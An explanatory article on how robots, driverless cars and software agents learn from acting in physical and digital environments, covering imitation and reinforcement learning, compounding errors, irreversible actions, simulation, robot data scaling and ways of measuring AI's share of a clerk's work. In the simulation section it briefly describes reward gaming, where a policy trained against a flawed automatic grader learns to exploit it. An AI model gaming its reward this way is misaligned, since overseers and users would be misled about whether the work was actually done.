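# How AI systems learn from physical and digital environments, and how much real work they can take over

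## What learning from an environment means, and what a share of work can mean

An AI system learns from an environment when it acts on something, observes the result and changes its later behaviour in response. The environment may be physical, like a kitchen or a road, or digital, like a computer desktop or a company's customer records. Robots, driverless cars and software agents (programs, usually built around a language model, that use tools to work through a job step by step) all learn partly in this way, and businesses are giving them increasing amounts of real work. However, "the share of work AI does" has no fixed meaning until someone decides what to count.

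### The loop of acting and learning

The standard description of learning from an environment comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. An agent, meaning whatever does the learning and choosing, receives some representation of the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then changes, partly because of that action, and the agent receives a representation of the new state together with a reward, a number that scores how it is doing. This repeats until the end of the episode, which is one complete attempt at a task, such as playing a game of chess, getting through a maze or folding a shirt. The agent tries to maximise the total reward over the episode, R₁ + R₂ + R₃ and so on up to the last step, so a move that reduces the reward now can still be the right one.

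The agent's rule for choosing its next action from what it observes is its policy. Learning consists in changing that rule.

The boundary between an agent and its environment depends on what the agent can control. Sutton and Barto count a robot's own motors and joints as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will. They also include the reward calculation in the environment, since it defines the task and the agent should not be able to change it.

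*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studies fleets of up to 96 two-armed robots that pool what they learn. One of its five tasks is folding a T-shirt. The robot's observations are images from one camera on its head and two on its wrists, plus readings of its joints. Its actions are changes in the positions of its arm joints. Folding takes about 40 seconds, and at the end a person records 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements.

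A software agent updating customer records follows the same loop, but without a body. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), built at the software company Salesforce, tests agents on 555 such tasks. (CRM stands for customer relationship management, the software firms use to keep track of their customers.) The agent acts by calling tools and writing messages to a simulated customer. It observes the conversation, its instructions and whatever the tools return, but never the underlying database. In one run, the agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply to the customer and the choice and order of its tool calls all passed their checks. The error showed up only in a check of the final records, where the loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155. Across sixteen AI systems, the share of tasks that passed every check ranged from 64% to 84%.

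Developers can also use this kind of final check as a reward in training. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) describes a language model for business software. In one of the model's training environments, the reward is 1 if the agent's actions reproduce the correct end state and 0 otherwise. In the simulated conversations, the reward is the share of the customer's questions that a judging model counts as resolved, but it drops to zero if the agent makes the same tool call twice in a row.

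### Stored text, demonstrations, and trial and error

Most of what a language model can do came from training on a huge amount of text that people had already written, not from any such loop. That text may include many descriptions of folding a shirt, but the model never moved a shirt while training on it.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) calls the present the era of human data and expects a new generation of agents to learn mainly from their own experience. Physics World, reporting on a talk by Silver, compared learning from stored data to a student cramming for an exam and learning from experience to a baby exploring its world. Silver and Sutton both made their names in reinforcement learning, so they are forecasting as advocates. In practice, developers mostly combine learning from stored data with learning from experience.

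Imitation learning uses data that is closer to action than text is. A person does the job, often by teleoperation (controlling the robot remotely), and a computer records what the cameras showed and what the person did at each moment. Training then adjusts the policy, without needing a reward, until it gives the same action in the same situation. However, the method gives the policy no experience of making mistakes. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent learning to book flights. Its training data contain only successful bookings, so it never learns which error message follows an invalid date. When such an agent makes a mistake, it ends up in situations its training did not cover, where further mistakes are more likely.

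Reinforcement learning uses no worked answers. Sutton and Barto stress in the textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, that nobody tells the learner which action to take. It tries actions and shifts its policy towards the ones that earned more reward. This requires a reward, which is often missing in practice. Zhang and colleagues point out that a web form may appear to have gone through with no sign of whether the agent filled in each field correctly. The learner must also work out which earlier action caused a later success or failure, which is called credit assignment. If a shirt comes out crooked at second 38, the cause may be a bad grip at second 5.

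Physical Intelligence first trained the laundry robot in π*0.6 (2025) to copy demonstrations. Next, the robot worked while a person stood by to take over remotely when it made a mistake, which produced examples of how to recover from the robot's own errors. Then it practised, with each attempt scored by its outcome. According to the company, copying alone will get a robot to succeed half the time without much trouble, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

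In the fleet study, which followed a similar sequence, robots succeeded in an average of 36.3% of trials across five tasks after copying demonstrations, 81.0% after human corrections and 97.3% after learning from their own runs. On the T-shirt task, learning from their own runs raised the robots' success rate from 85.8% to 98.3%. This training was a hybrid rather than textbook reinforcement learning, because it copied actions from successful runs and gave extra weight to moments that resembled the lead-up to a failure.

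### Tasks, workflows and jobs

A task is one unit of work within a job. Researchers usually take their tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Its list, *Task Statements*, has 18,838 entries, each linked to exactly one occupation. According to the database's news page, *What's New?* (2026), the current release is from August 2026, and 912 occupations have data from people who do the job or know it well.

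The tasks on these lists differ in importance. O*NET lists 28 tasks for *Billing and Posting Clerks*. One is verifying billing data and correcting errors, which sounds central to the job. Others are weighing envelopes to work out the postage and taking orders for imprinted checks. In a plain count, each task is one twenty-eighth of the occupation. O*NET does separate core tasks from supplemental ones, using workers' ratings of relevance and importance, but researchers have to choose to use that distinction.

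A workflow is a chain of tasks, with handovers and checks, that produces something a client or employer can use, such as an invoice that the customer accepts rather than just a correctly filled-in field. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. A workflow can involve several jobs, and a job can contribute to many workflows. For example, one invoice may pass through sales, the warehouse and accounts, while one clerk works on many invoices. The government's task lists do not record the order in which people do tasks, so anyone studying workflows has to get it from another source.

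Automation means that AI does a task alone, and augmentation means that AI helps a person do it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. Suppose AI fetches, analyses and drafts in one run, and the data scientist checks only the draft. Fetching and analysis then count as automation and drafting as augmentation, while defining the question and presenting the report remain manual. AI is involved in three of the five steps and does two of them alone, but it doesn't complete the whole workflow alone. The data scientist's task list also shrinks from five to three, because the three AI steps become one task of making a request and checking the result, so the number of tasks in a job can depend on whether they are counted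 before or after AI is introduced.

### Exposure, capability, use and replacement

Exposure is an estimate that AI could do a task or speed it up substantially, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A common measure, which the AI company Anthropic takes from a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, is whether a language model could make the task at least twice as fast. An exposure rating is a judgement based on a description of the work, and it doesn't require an AI system to attempt it. Capability, in the stricter sense, is what a system manages when somebody gives it the work and checks the result, as in the customer-records test.

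Use means what people actually have AI do. Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills, which Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully exposed but which Anthropic has not observed its Claude models doing. The rating may well be right even so, since legal constraints, software that does not connect or the need for a person to verify the result can each keep a feasible task out of the usage records. Anthropic's measure, observed exposure, counts feasible tasks only where the company also sees enough work-related use, and it gives automation more weight than augmentation.

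Replacement is a change in how many people employers need, and it does not follow from any of the above. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report from OpenAI, gives the example of court reporters. Some measures rank them among the five most exposed occupations, yet most jurisdictions still legally require a human to certify each transcript. Demand also matters, since customers may buy more of a service once it gets cheaper. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) likewise treats exposure as potential change to tasks, only some of which will end in job loss.

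Measuring replacement requires employment data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll data on millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. They also found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

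### A billing clerk's week

The share of work AI can do depends heavily on what is counted, as an invented billing clerk shows. She works 40 hours a week, as 62% of real billing clerks report doing, and in that time she sends out 20 invoices and does eight kinds of task. In this example, AI can do four of the eight, a number chosen for the arithmetic and not as an assessment of current models.

| Kind of task | Hours a week | Can AI do it? |
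|---|---|---|
| Copy order details into the billing system | 3 | Yes |
| Work out charges, discounts and tax | 3 | Yes |
| Draft the invoice | 2 | Yes |
| File invoices and supporting documents | 2 | Yes |
| Check flagged charges against the contract | 8 | No |
| Settle discrepancies with sales and the warehouse | 9 | No |
| Phone customers about disputed bills | 8 | No |
| Approve credits and special terms | 5 | No |

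For the same week and the same software, the share of the clerk's work that AI can do depends on whether we count tasks, hours or completed workflows. AI can do four of the eight tasks, or 50%. Those happen to be the quick ones, so they account for only 10 of the 40 hours, or 25%. Of the 20 invoices, 17 hit at least one snag that needs the clerk, such as a charge that does not match the contract. AI handles the other three from start to finish without human help, so it completes 15% of the workflows.

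The figures can fall in a different order. If AI could do only the discrepancies and the contract checks, it would cover 25% of the tasks and more than 42% of the hours but would finish no invoices.

AI's share of the work can also be measured in money. If the clerk earns the same hourly rate for everything, AI's share of the wage bill equals its share of hours. But suppose her employer could hire someone for the four routine tasks at $18 an hour and would have to pay $26 for the rest. The routine work is then worth $180 out of $960, or 19%. Measuring by the value of output can give an even smaller share. Suppose the week's invoices total $100,000, and the three that AI handled on its own are small standard orders worth $4,000 in all. AI's share of the billing is then 4%.

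Output can also mean how much more the clerk gets done. If AI does ten hours of the work, she can send 20 invoices in 30 hours, so in a full week she could send nearly 27, a third more. If she spends four hours checking the AI's work, the gain falls to about 18%, and if there are no more invoices to send, it is zero. Under the twice-as-fast yardstick, 50% of her tasks would count as exposed even if AI only halved the time those four tasks take, which would save her five hours.

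None of these percentages can be converted into a number of jobs lost. According to O*NET, the United States had 429,800 billing and posting clerks in 2024. Multiplying that by the invented clerk's 15% or 50% gives about 64,000 or 215,000, but neither figure is a forecast of how many clerks will lose their jobs.

### Which evidence answers which question

Theory can explain why a policy that copies a clerk well at each step may still get a whole invoice wrong, but not how often a given product will do so. Measuring that rate requires experiments and records of systems in use, and the results apply only to the systems and conditions studied. Estimates built from task lists cover what AI might affect across a whole economy, including occupations in which nobody has tested it. In tests on professional work, a judge assesses a finished piece of work, so these tests come closest to counting completed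 workflows.

Usage records show what a company's customers hand over to AI today, but often not whether the results were good. Surveys of workers and managers add information that logs do not contain, such as time spent on checking, though people may misjudge their own time. Forecasts add expectations about dates, which can later prove wrong. Case reports show that a failure can happen, and often how, but they rarely include a count of runs without a failure, so they usually cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

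## Why learning by acting is hard in theory

Much of the theory of machine learning assumes that the examples a system sees do not depend on its earlier answers. That is true of a program that labels photographs, which gets the same next photograph whether its last answer was right or wrong. But a robot that grips a shirt badly must then handle a crumpled shirt, and a software agent that edits the wrong file must keep working in a project with a new fault. The theory's guarantees therefore do not carry over to systems that act.

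### Compounding errors

If someone drives in the middle of the lane for ten hours, the recording shows almost nothing about how to get back from the edge of the road. Like the agent that learned only from successful flight bookings, a policy that copies this recording is therefore more likely to make a mistake once it has already made one.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much worse a policy trained to imitate an expert can do than the expert. Suppose an episode has T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. The policy's expected total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that mistake can spoil.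 With 100 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, the extra penalty can reach 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only the step on which it happened.

The remedy is to train on the situations that the policy itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A first policy copies the expert's demonstrations. That policy then runs, mistakes included, and the expert marks the right action for every situation it got into. Those answers join the old data, a new policy trains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. For a policy with error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight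 afterwards. If u is 2, the extra cost in the 100-step example is at most 0.2. (DAgger's full guarantee adds a term that does not grow with T.)

This near-linear growth depends on an expert who can answer for any situation, a policy flexible enough to match the answers, and a number of training rounds that grows roughly with the length of the episode. Mistakes must also be recoverable. If one wrong action can ruin everything after it, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T and the growth is quadratic again.

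Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied the idea to software agents that fix bugs. A stronger model took some turns in each training run, fewer as training went on. It also supplied its own answer for every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, the two small models they trained solved 27.3% and 29.8%. That was 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than the same models solved with the best rival training method.

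Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that copying alone can achieve linear rather than quadratic growth if training uses the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a policy for giving the expert's actual action a low probability. Their proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that one rule covers all time steps, and that the policy can represent the expert's rule. With experts who vary their actions, quadratic growth can be unavoidable. With noisy experts, learning from fixed recordings can depend exponentially on episode length, while learning with an expert who can be consulted during training depends on it only polynomially, according to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026).

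Robots face a further problem because their actions are continuous. A software agent choosing among ten buttons can match the expert exactly, whereas a robot setting a joint angle will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these errors can grow exponentially with episode length, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. Their result covers policies that are smooth, have little or no randomness, and learn only from demonstrations. Demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations avoid the problem. In the paper's constructed example, action chunking, in which the policy commits to several movements at a time, also avoids it. If the system is unstable, like a pole balanced on a hand, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the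 worst case.

Only experiments can show how often real tasks resemble the worst case. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added small errors to robot movements in twelve simulated tasks and tracked whether they grew. At most points, the measurement could not determine whether the errors grew or shrank. Where it could, they grew more often than they shrank, and letting the policy replan at every step rarely made growing errors shrink. Goyal concludes that developers should explicitly train policies to recover from errors and not expect them to learn this from copying.

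### What 99% per step comes to

Discussions of software agents often use a simpler calculation. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, 100 steps in a row succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives 90.4% for ten steps at the same 99% reliability, and 90.5% for 100 steps at 99.9% reliability. The formula assumes that every step is necessary and that errors are independent and never corrected.

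Agents are much more likely to get through long tasks if they can catch and fix their mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* with a model in which an agent has a 3% chance of making a mistake at each step. An unfixed mistake has a 5% chance per step of becoming a failure beyond repair. An agent that never notices its mistakes gets through 100 steps without such a failure about 10% of the time. An agent with a 25% chance per step of catching and fixing an existing mistake succeeds about 60% of the time, although it makes mistakes just as often.

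Those numbers are invented, and actual agents may be poor at catching mistakes. Wang and colleagues also had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover.

Errors are also not independent, so a model can do better or worse on long tasks than the formula predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of software requests, one model passed 94.9% of subtasks individually. If its errors were independent, it would pass about 35% of chains of twenty subtasks, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the chain test does not recheck every intermediate step. The other likely reason is that a model that can handle the early parts of a system tends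 to handle the later parts too. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a model that completed 75.8% of short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 33%, but the model completed 22.2%.

The 37% figure is therefore a baseline, not a forecast. Length alone does not prevent success either. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that did this by splitting the task into the smallest possible steps, though few jobs can be split so cleanly. For an even chance of completing a million steps without an error, the error rate left after any checking has to be below about one in 1.4 million per step.

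### Rare rewards and credit assignment

A reward is sparse when it comes rarely, typically once, at the end of a task. The learner then has to judge hundreds of actions from one number. Physical Intelligence gives the example of an espresso-making robot that fails to insert the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, because it picked up the basket at a bad angle much earlier.

The usual tool for credit assignment is a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come from a given situation if the policy carries on as usual. When the only reward is 1 for success at the end, the value is the chance of success. Suppose the espresso robot succeeds 80% of the time from just before it reaches for the portafilter, but only 30% of the time after a crooked grasp. The advantage of an action is the expected reward after taking it minus the value just before it, so the crooked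 grasp has an advantage of 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. When the insertion then fails, the value falls only from 0.3 to 0. The grasp therefore gets most of the blame, and training makes grasps like it less likely.

However, the value function also has to be learned from the same scarce data. *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this goes wrong on real robots. The standard method passes information about a reward back one step at a time, which is slow when the reward comes only at the end. The stored data also mix old policies, demonstrations and human corrections, so a value function fitted to them may reflect this mixture instead of the current policy, and may underrate a recovery the robot has only just learned. On the paper's phone-assembly task, rival methods could give credit to a gripper that had closed on nothing.

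In the digital case, a common method runs several attempts at the same task and treats each attempt's score minus the group average as its advantage. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the batch. Errors can also occur long before they become visible. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the typical error occurred 18% of the way through, and the typical delay before it became visible was 67% of the run.

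### Exploration

A learner can't learn from a reward until it earns one. Suppose a task requires ten choices in a row, each with four options and only one right answer. Random attempts would succeed about once in 4¹⁰ tries, or roughly one in a million. Demonstrations have other limits, but they help here because they start the policy near success. The stronger model in the bug-fixing study helped in the same way, by guiding early attempts to a useful result when the student alone would have failed.

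Once a system has learned one way to do a job, exploring other ways competes with doing the job well. A robot that has found a slow but safe way to fold a shirt will not find a faster one unless it sometimes risks a bad fold, and an agent that pages through invoices one by one may never try the search box. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these trials have real consequences on a working system, so operators limit them. The resulting records cover few of the situations the learner needs to know about.

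### Hidden conditions, delays and change

The learner seldom observes everything that matters. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention wear in a robot's joints, deposits inside pipes and the state of mind of a website's users. The effects of these hidden conditions look random to the learner, because the same action in what appears to be the same situation has different results. Software agents face the same problem when, for example, a colleague changes a customer's record after the agent reads it but before the agent writes to it. Giving the policy a memory of earlier observations helps when they contain clues, such as a motor responding more slowly over the last hour.

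Delays make credit assignment harder because the system takes other actions before the result arrives. A robot vehicle's brakes may respond late, and a recommendation service may wait weeks to learn whether a customer liked what it suggested.

The environment may also change while the learner is still working it out. Pumps lose efficiency, websites move their buttons and companies rewrite their discount rules. Experience that was once accurate can then mislead the learner, and nothing marks which parts are out of date.

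### Actions that cannot be undone

Trial and error assumes that the learner can try again. Some mistakes, such as breaking a cup or sending a customer the wrong message, can't be undone, and these make u large in the DAgger bound. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's beliefs from its changes to the world. Operators can always roll back the beliefs by deleting part of the agent's working text, but they can only partly roll back its changes to the world.

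*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates 536 tools that software agents use and puts 115 of them, or 21.5%, in the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, agreed exactly with about half, and judged most of the other tools harder to undo than their draft ratings indicated. A backup cannot make someone forget a leaked document, and restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work.

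Sometimes the agent doesn't know whether its action took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $1,200 subscription payment that goes through while the confirmation gets lost. The agent sees an error, tries again and charges the customer twice. In the paper's tests with two small open models, simple retrying duplicated an action in 53% of trials. There were no duplicates on the three tasks where the server could recognise a repeated request by an attached key, so how much harm a mistake does depends on the environment as well as on the policy.

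### Forgetting

A neural network keeps all its skills in one set of numerical weights. Training on a new task changes weights that older tasks rely on, so a robot that practises opening drawers may get worse at picking things up, and a language model trained heavily on spreadsheets may write worse emails. Researchers call severe cases "catastrophic forgetting".

The standard protection against forgetting is rehearsal, which means continuing to train on old data. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies by trial and error in simulation and, at every update, penalised them for departing from a stock of real demonstrations. But when the environment changes, rehearsal conflicts with adaptation because some of the old data reflect behaviour the policy should unlearn, and the developer has to decide which data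 those are.

### The 2019 list, seven years on

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, who worked at Google's research laboratories, listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory:

- learning from fixed records
- learning from few samples
- handling many continuous measurements and movements
- respecting safety limits
- coping with hidden or changing conditions
- unclear or competing goals
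- explaining decisions to operators
- responding in real time
- delays

A year later, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built these obstacles into a set of simulated test tasks in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*.

The third problem has eased most, as vision-language-action models now turn camera images directly into arm movements. The first two have also eased. Physical Intelligence and Yang and colleagues train on mixtures of previously collected data, and Shi and colleagues needed only 20 to 50 human demonstrations per task because they started from models that had already learned from large robot data sets. The 2019 list was also based on the assumption that there is often only one copy of the real system, a limit that fleets of robots have partly overcome. Progress on real-time response is mixed. Chunking gives a large, slow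 model time to compute, but the robot cannot react to new observations until the chunk ends.

The problems caused by safety limits, hidden conditions and unclear goals have eased less. Making a model bigger does not by itself show how worn the inside of a joint is, or what a company wants when speed and accuracy conflict. Dangerous events are rare in the records of a well-run system, so collecting more of those records adds few examples.

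### Why simulation helps and why it misleads

A simulator removes several of these difficulties. Nothing breaks, every episode can start from the same state, and the program knows the exact position of every object, so it can score attempts automatically. But the policy learns to act in a simulated world that differs from the real one. Cloth, friction and contact are hard to model, and training makes the errors matter more because it favors whatever behavior scores well. If the simulated gripper holds objects a little too firmly, the policy will come to depend on grips that would slip in reality.

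The study by Shi and colleagues shows both effects on a real robot arm. Across four tabletop tasks, one model succeeded in 9.1% of trials after copying only real demonstrations, 40.0% after also copying simulated ones, and 64.0% after adding trial and error in simulation. A second model's success rates were 26.7%, 45.9% and 66.1%. But when the second model learned to pick and place objects in a simulator with heavily varied textures and was then used on the real arm without further training, it succeeded in 10.9% of trials, compared with 81.3% for the combined method. There were few trials, only 20 for each of the two drawer tasks, but that last gap is too large to be chance.

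For software agents, the practice environment can be the actual program, so it doesn't need to simulate physics. The artificial parts are the people, the outside services and the scoring. *APIFlow-Bench* had a reviewer attack its automatic grader. The reviewer found six ways to make it reject correct work or accept wrong answers, and the developers fixed all six. A policy trained against an unfixed grader could have learned to exploit the flaws, which is called reward gaming.

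### The time needed for 100,000 episodes

Suppose a policy needs 100,000 episodes of ten minutes each. That is a million minutes, or about 16,700 hours.

| Set-up | Episodes for each | Time, running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | 100,000 | 694 days |
| 100 robots | 1,000 | 7 days |
| 5,000 software copies | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The robot figures are optimistic. If someone needs two minutes to put the objects back after each episode, the single robot takes 833 days. Using a hundred robots shortens the wait but not the total robot time. If one person watches each robot, supervision alone takes about eight working years. Software copies reset in moments, and a simulator may also run faster than real time, but both still use computing power, especially when a large language model has to choose every action.

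Parallel copies also speed up data collection more than learning. If 5,000 copies all finish an episode before the policy changes, 100,000 episodes allow only 20 rounds of improvement. A single robot could in principle adjust after each episode.

### Physical and digital difficulties

Compounding errors, credit assignment, exploration, hidden conditions, change and forgetting affect both robots and software agents. Robots also face wear, slow practice, the labour of resetting a scene, and continuous movements that are never exactly right. Software agents can practise on thousands of identical copies of their environment, but they lose this advantage on a live system, because a company has only one real customer database and cannot undo what its customers have already experienced. In use, software agents can also send money or private data to strangers within seconds, and a firm that runs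 one policy on thousands of accounts may repeat the same mistake on all of them.

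## What robots and driverless cars have learned, in experiments and in service

Language models learned from text that people had written for other purposes. No comparable record of robot movements exists, and roboticists disagree about how much that matters. Some expect robots to improve the way language models did once companies have collected enough recordings. Others think engineers will still have to build in much of what a robot needs to know.

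### The dispute over data

Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need training data that pairs video with the motion commands a robot carried out. The largest such dataset that people had recorded by teleoperation contained about one year of data. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years.

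Goldberg doubts that simulation or internet video can fill the gap. Simulators work well for robots that fly or walk, but when a robot handles objects, an error of less than a millimetre can make it drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet reliably recover exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. Goldberg would rather put robots to work soon, using conventional engineering wherever learning is still unreliable, and let them collect data on the job. He has a stake in this approach because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose parcel-sorting machines work this way.

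Teleoperation is expensive because every hour of recording takes a robot and a person to steer it. Brian Potter (2026) adds in *How to Train Your Robot* that operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work hard to demonstrate, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

*Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), published in Science Robotics, summarises a debate among six roboticists that Goldberg moderated in May 2025. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* also describes the arguments. Russ Tedrake, who argued for relying on data, described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As his team added demonstrations across many tasks, the robot began to recover from its mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand. Leslie Kaelbling answered that systems without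 an underlying model may work for a while and then suddenly fail. Aude Billard argued that physical tasks vary without limit, so a bigger data set alone may still produce a brittle robot.

Their disagreement is narrower than the wording of the motion. Tedrake expects the field to need both data and models, and considers it unsettled which should lead. They disagree mainly about whether rare situations will stop being a problem once there are enough recordings, or whether there will always be another that nobody has recorded.

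### Eleven years of recordings against 100,000

Since then, companies have found ways to record skilled movement without a robot. The electronics company Xiaomi collected recordings of people doing everyday tasks with hand-held grippers that resemble a robot's. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model trained on more than 100,000 hours of these recordings, which Xiaomi says cover more than 1,700 settings, including homes, shops, industrial sites and outdoor spaces.

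Other companies record people's bare hands. O'Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that the chipmaker NVIDIA has a million hours of first-person recordings with head and hand tracking, and has published a tenth of them. Dyna Robotics used more than a million hours of first-person video to train its model DYNA-2.

| Source of data | Years, without breaks | What it contains |
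|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's estimate for a vision-language model | 100,000 | Text and images, counted as human reading and viewing time |
| YouTube, according to Goldberg | 35,000 | Video without movement data |
| Largest teleoperated set in mid-2025 | 1 | Video and the robot's own movements |
| Ambi Robotics | 22 | Records of robots sorting parcels |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | 11 | Video and the movements of a hand-held gripper |
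| NVIDIA | 114 | First-person video with head and hand tracking |
| Dyna Robotics | 114 | First-person video |

The years in this table measure different things, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. Goldberg's 100,000 years are the time a person would take to read and look at the material, while Xiaomi's 11 years are the time the sensors were running. At 250 words a minute, an hour of reading covers 15,000 words. An hour of gripper recordings, sampled 30 times a second, would contain 108,000 readings, but most of them would be nearly identical to the one before.

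Robots can also use some recordings more directly than others. A hand-held gripper records movement but not commands for a robot's joints, so Xiaomi's 11 years of recordings would not count as robot data by Goldberg's definition. Video of bare hands is even less directly usable. O'Shei points out that it doesn't capture the forces at the joints, the sense of touch or the limits of any particular robot's motors.

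Two assumptions in Goldberg's calculation look weak. The first is that a robot needs as much data as a language model, which nobody knows. The second is that the rate of collection stays constant. That rate has already risen if recordings are counted broadly, since NVIDIA's collection alone is more than a hundred times as long as the largest teleoperated dataset of mid-2025. His objection that video is not robot data is stronger, and testing it requires experiments on robots.

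### What more data and bigger models buy

Xiaomi trained its model in two stages. In the first, another AI model described how the scene changed in each short clip, and the robot model learned to produce the gripper movements that cause that change. Labelling all 100,000 hours took about two weeks. In the second stage, the model learned to control an actual robot and to follow the kind of instructions people normally give. This stage used about 10,000 hours of further data, more than 7,200 of them from Xiaomi's own robots.

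To find out what the first stage contributes, the team varied the amount of data in it and tested the finished models on four household jobs, such as putting away shoes and tidying a sofa, in rooms that were not in the training data. Computing costs limited these experiments to about 20,000 of the 100,000 hours. The robots succeeded in 26% of trials without the first stage, 53% with 2,500 hours of data, 69% with 10,000 hours, and 75% with 20,000 hours. On the shoe task, the success rate rose from zero to 75%.

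*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* concludes that the volume of data limits progress more than the size of the model, because extra data improved the models' predictions of recorded movements more than extra size did. The trials on real robots support this less clearly. Models with roughly 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) succeeded in 61%, 75% and 79% of trials. The average gain was 9 percentage points for each doubling in size, compared with about 7 points for each doubling of the data between 2,500 and 20,000 hours. The first few thousand hours clearly matter a great deal, but beyond that, the robot trials do not show that a company should spend money on more recordings rather than on a larger model.

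The team then tested how quickly the model learns new tasks, using four that were absent from Xiaomi's own robot data: packing a phone, loading a washing machine, refilling a printer and packing a box. After training on an average of nine hours of recordings per task, the model succeeded in 30 of 40 trials (75%), with ten trials per task. π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 16 of 40 (40%) after training on the same tasks. The gap is too large to put down to luck, but Xiaomi tested both models itself, and π0.5 was no longer Physical Intelligence's newest model.

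Dyna's results suggest that video of people can help too. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the company trained its model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of video, then gave each version some robot data. The four versions scored 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% on 14 tasks. The score for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at zero up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% at a million. If the company's own figures hold up, Goldberg was too pessimistic about video. But each gain took ten times as much video, and even the last version was far from reliable.

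A vision-language-action model usually has a backbone, which interprets the images and the instruction, and an action part, which produces movements. Size may matter more in the backbone, even when the backbone is not trained on robot data. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attached the same action part to backbones of between 2 billion and 552 billion parameters and trained only the action part. In one set of simulated tasks, the largest backbone succeeded in 87.8% of trials with 10 demonstrations per task, while one with 2 billion parameters reached 85.6% with 50. In another test, where the objects or surroundings differed from those in training, the largest backbone succeeded 45.1% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best of the others.

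General knowledge from text and images therefore seems to replace some robot data, mainly when robot data are scarce. In the first test, the largest backbone's lead over a 32-billion-parameter one almost disappeared when there were 50 demonstrations per task. The largest backbone's advantage is also hard to attribute to size alone. In a simulated kitchen test, backbones with 2 to 32 billion parameters performed about equally well, and only the 552-billion-parameter one did clearly better. That backbone came from a different developer, has a different design and received more than twice as many pieces of input for each observation.

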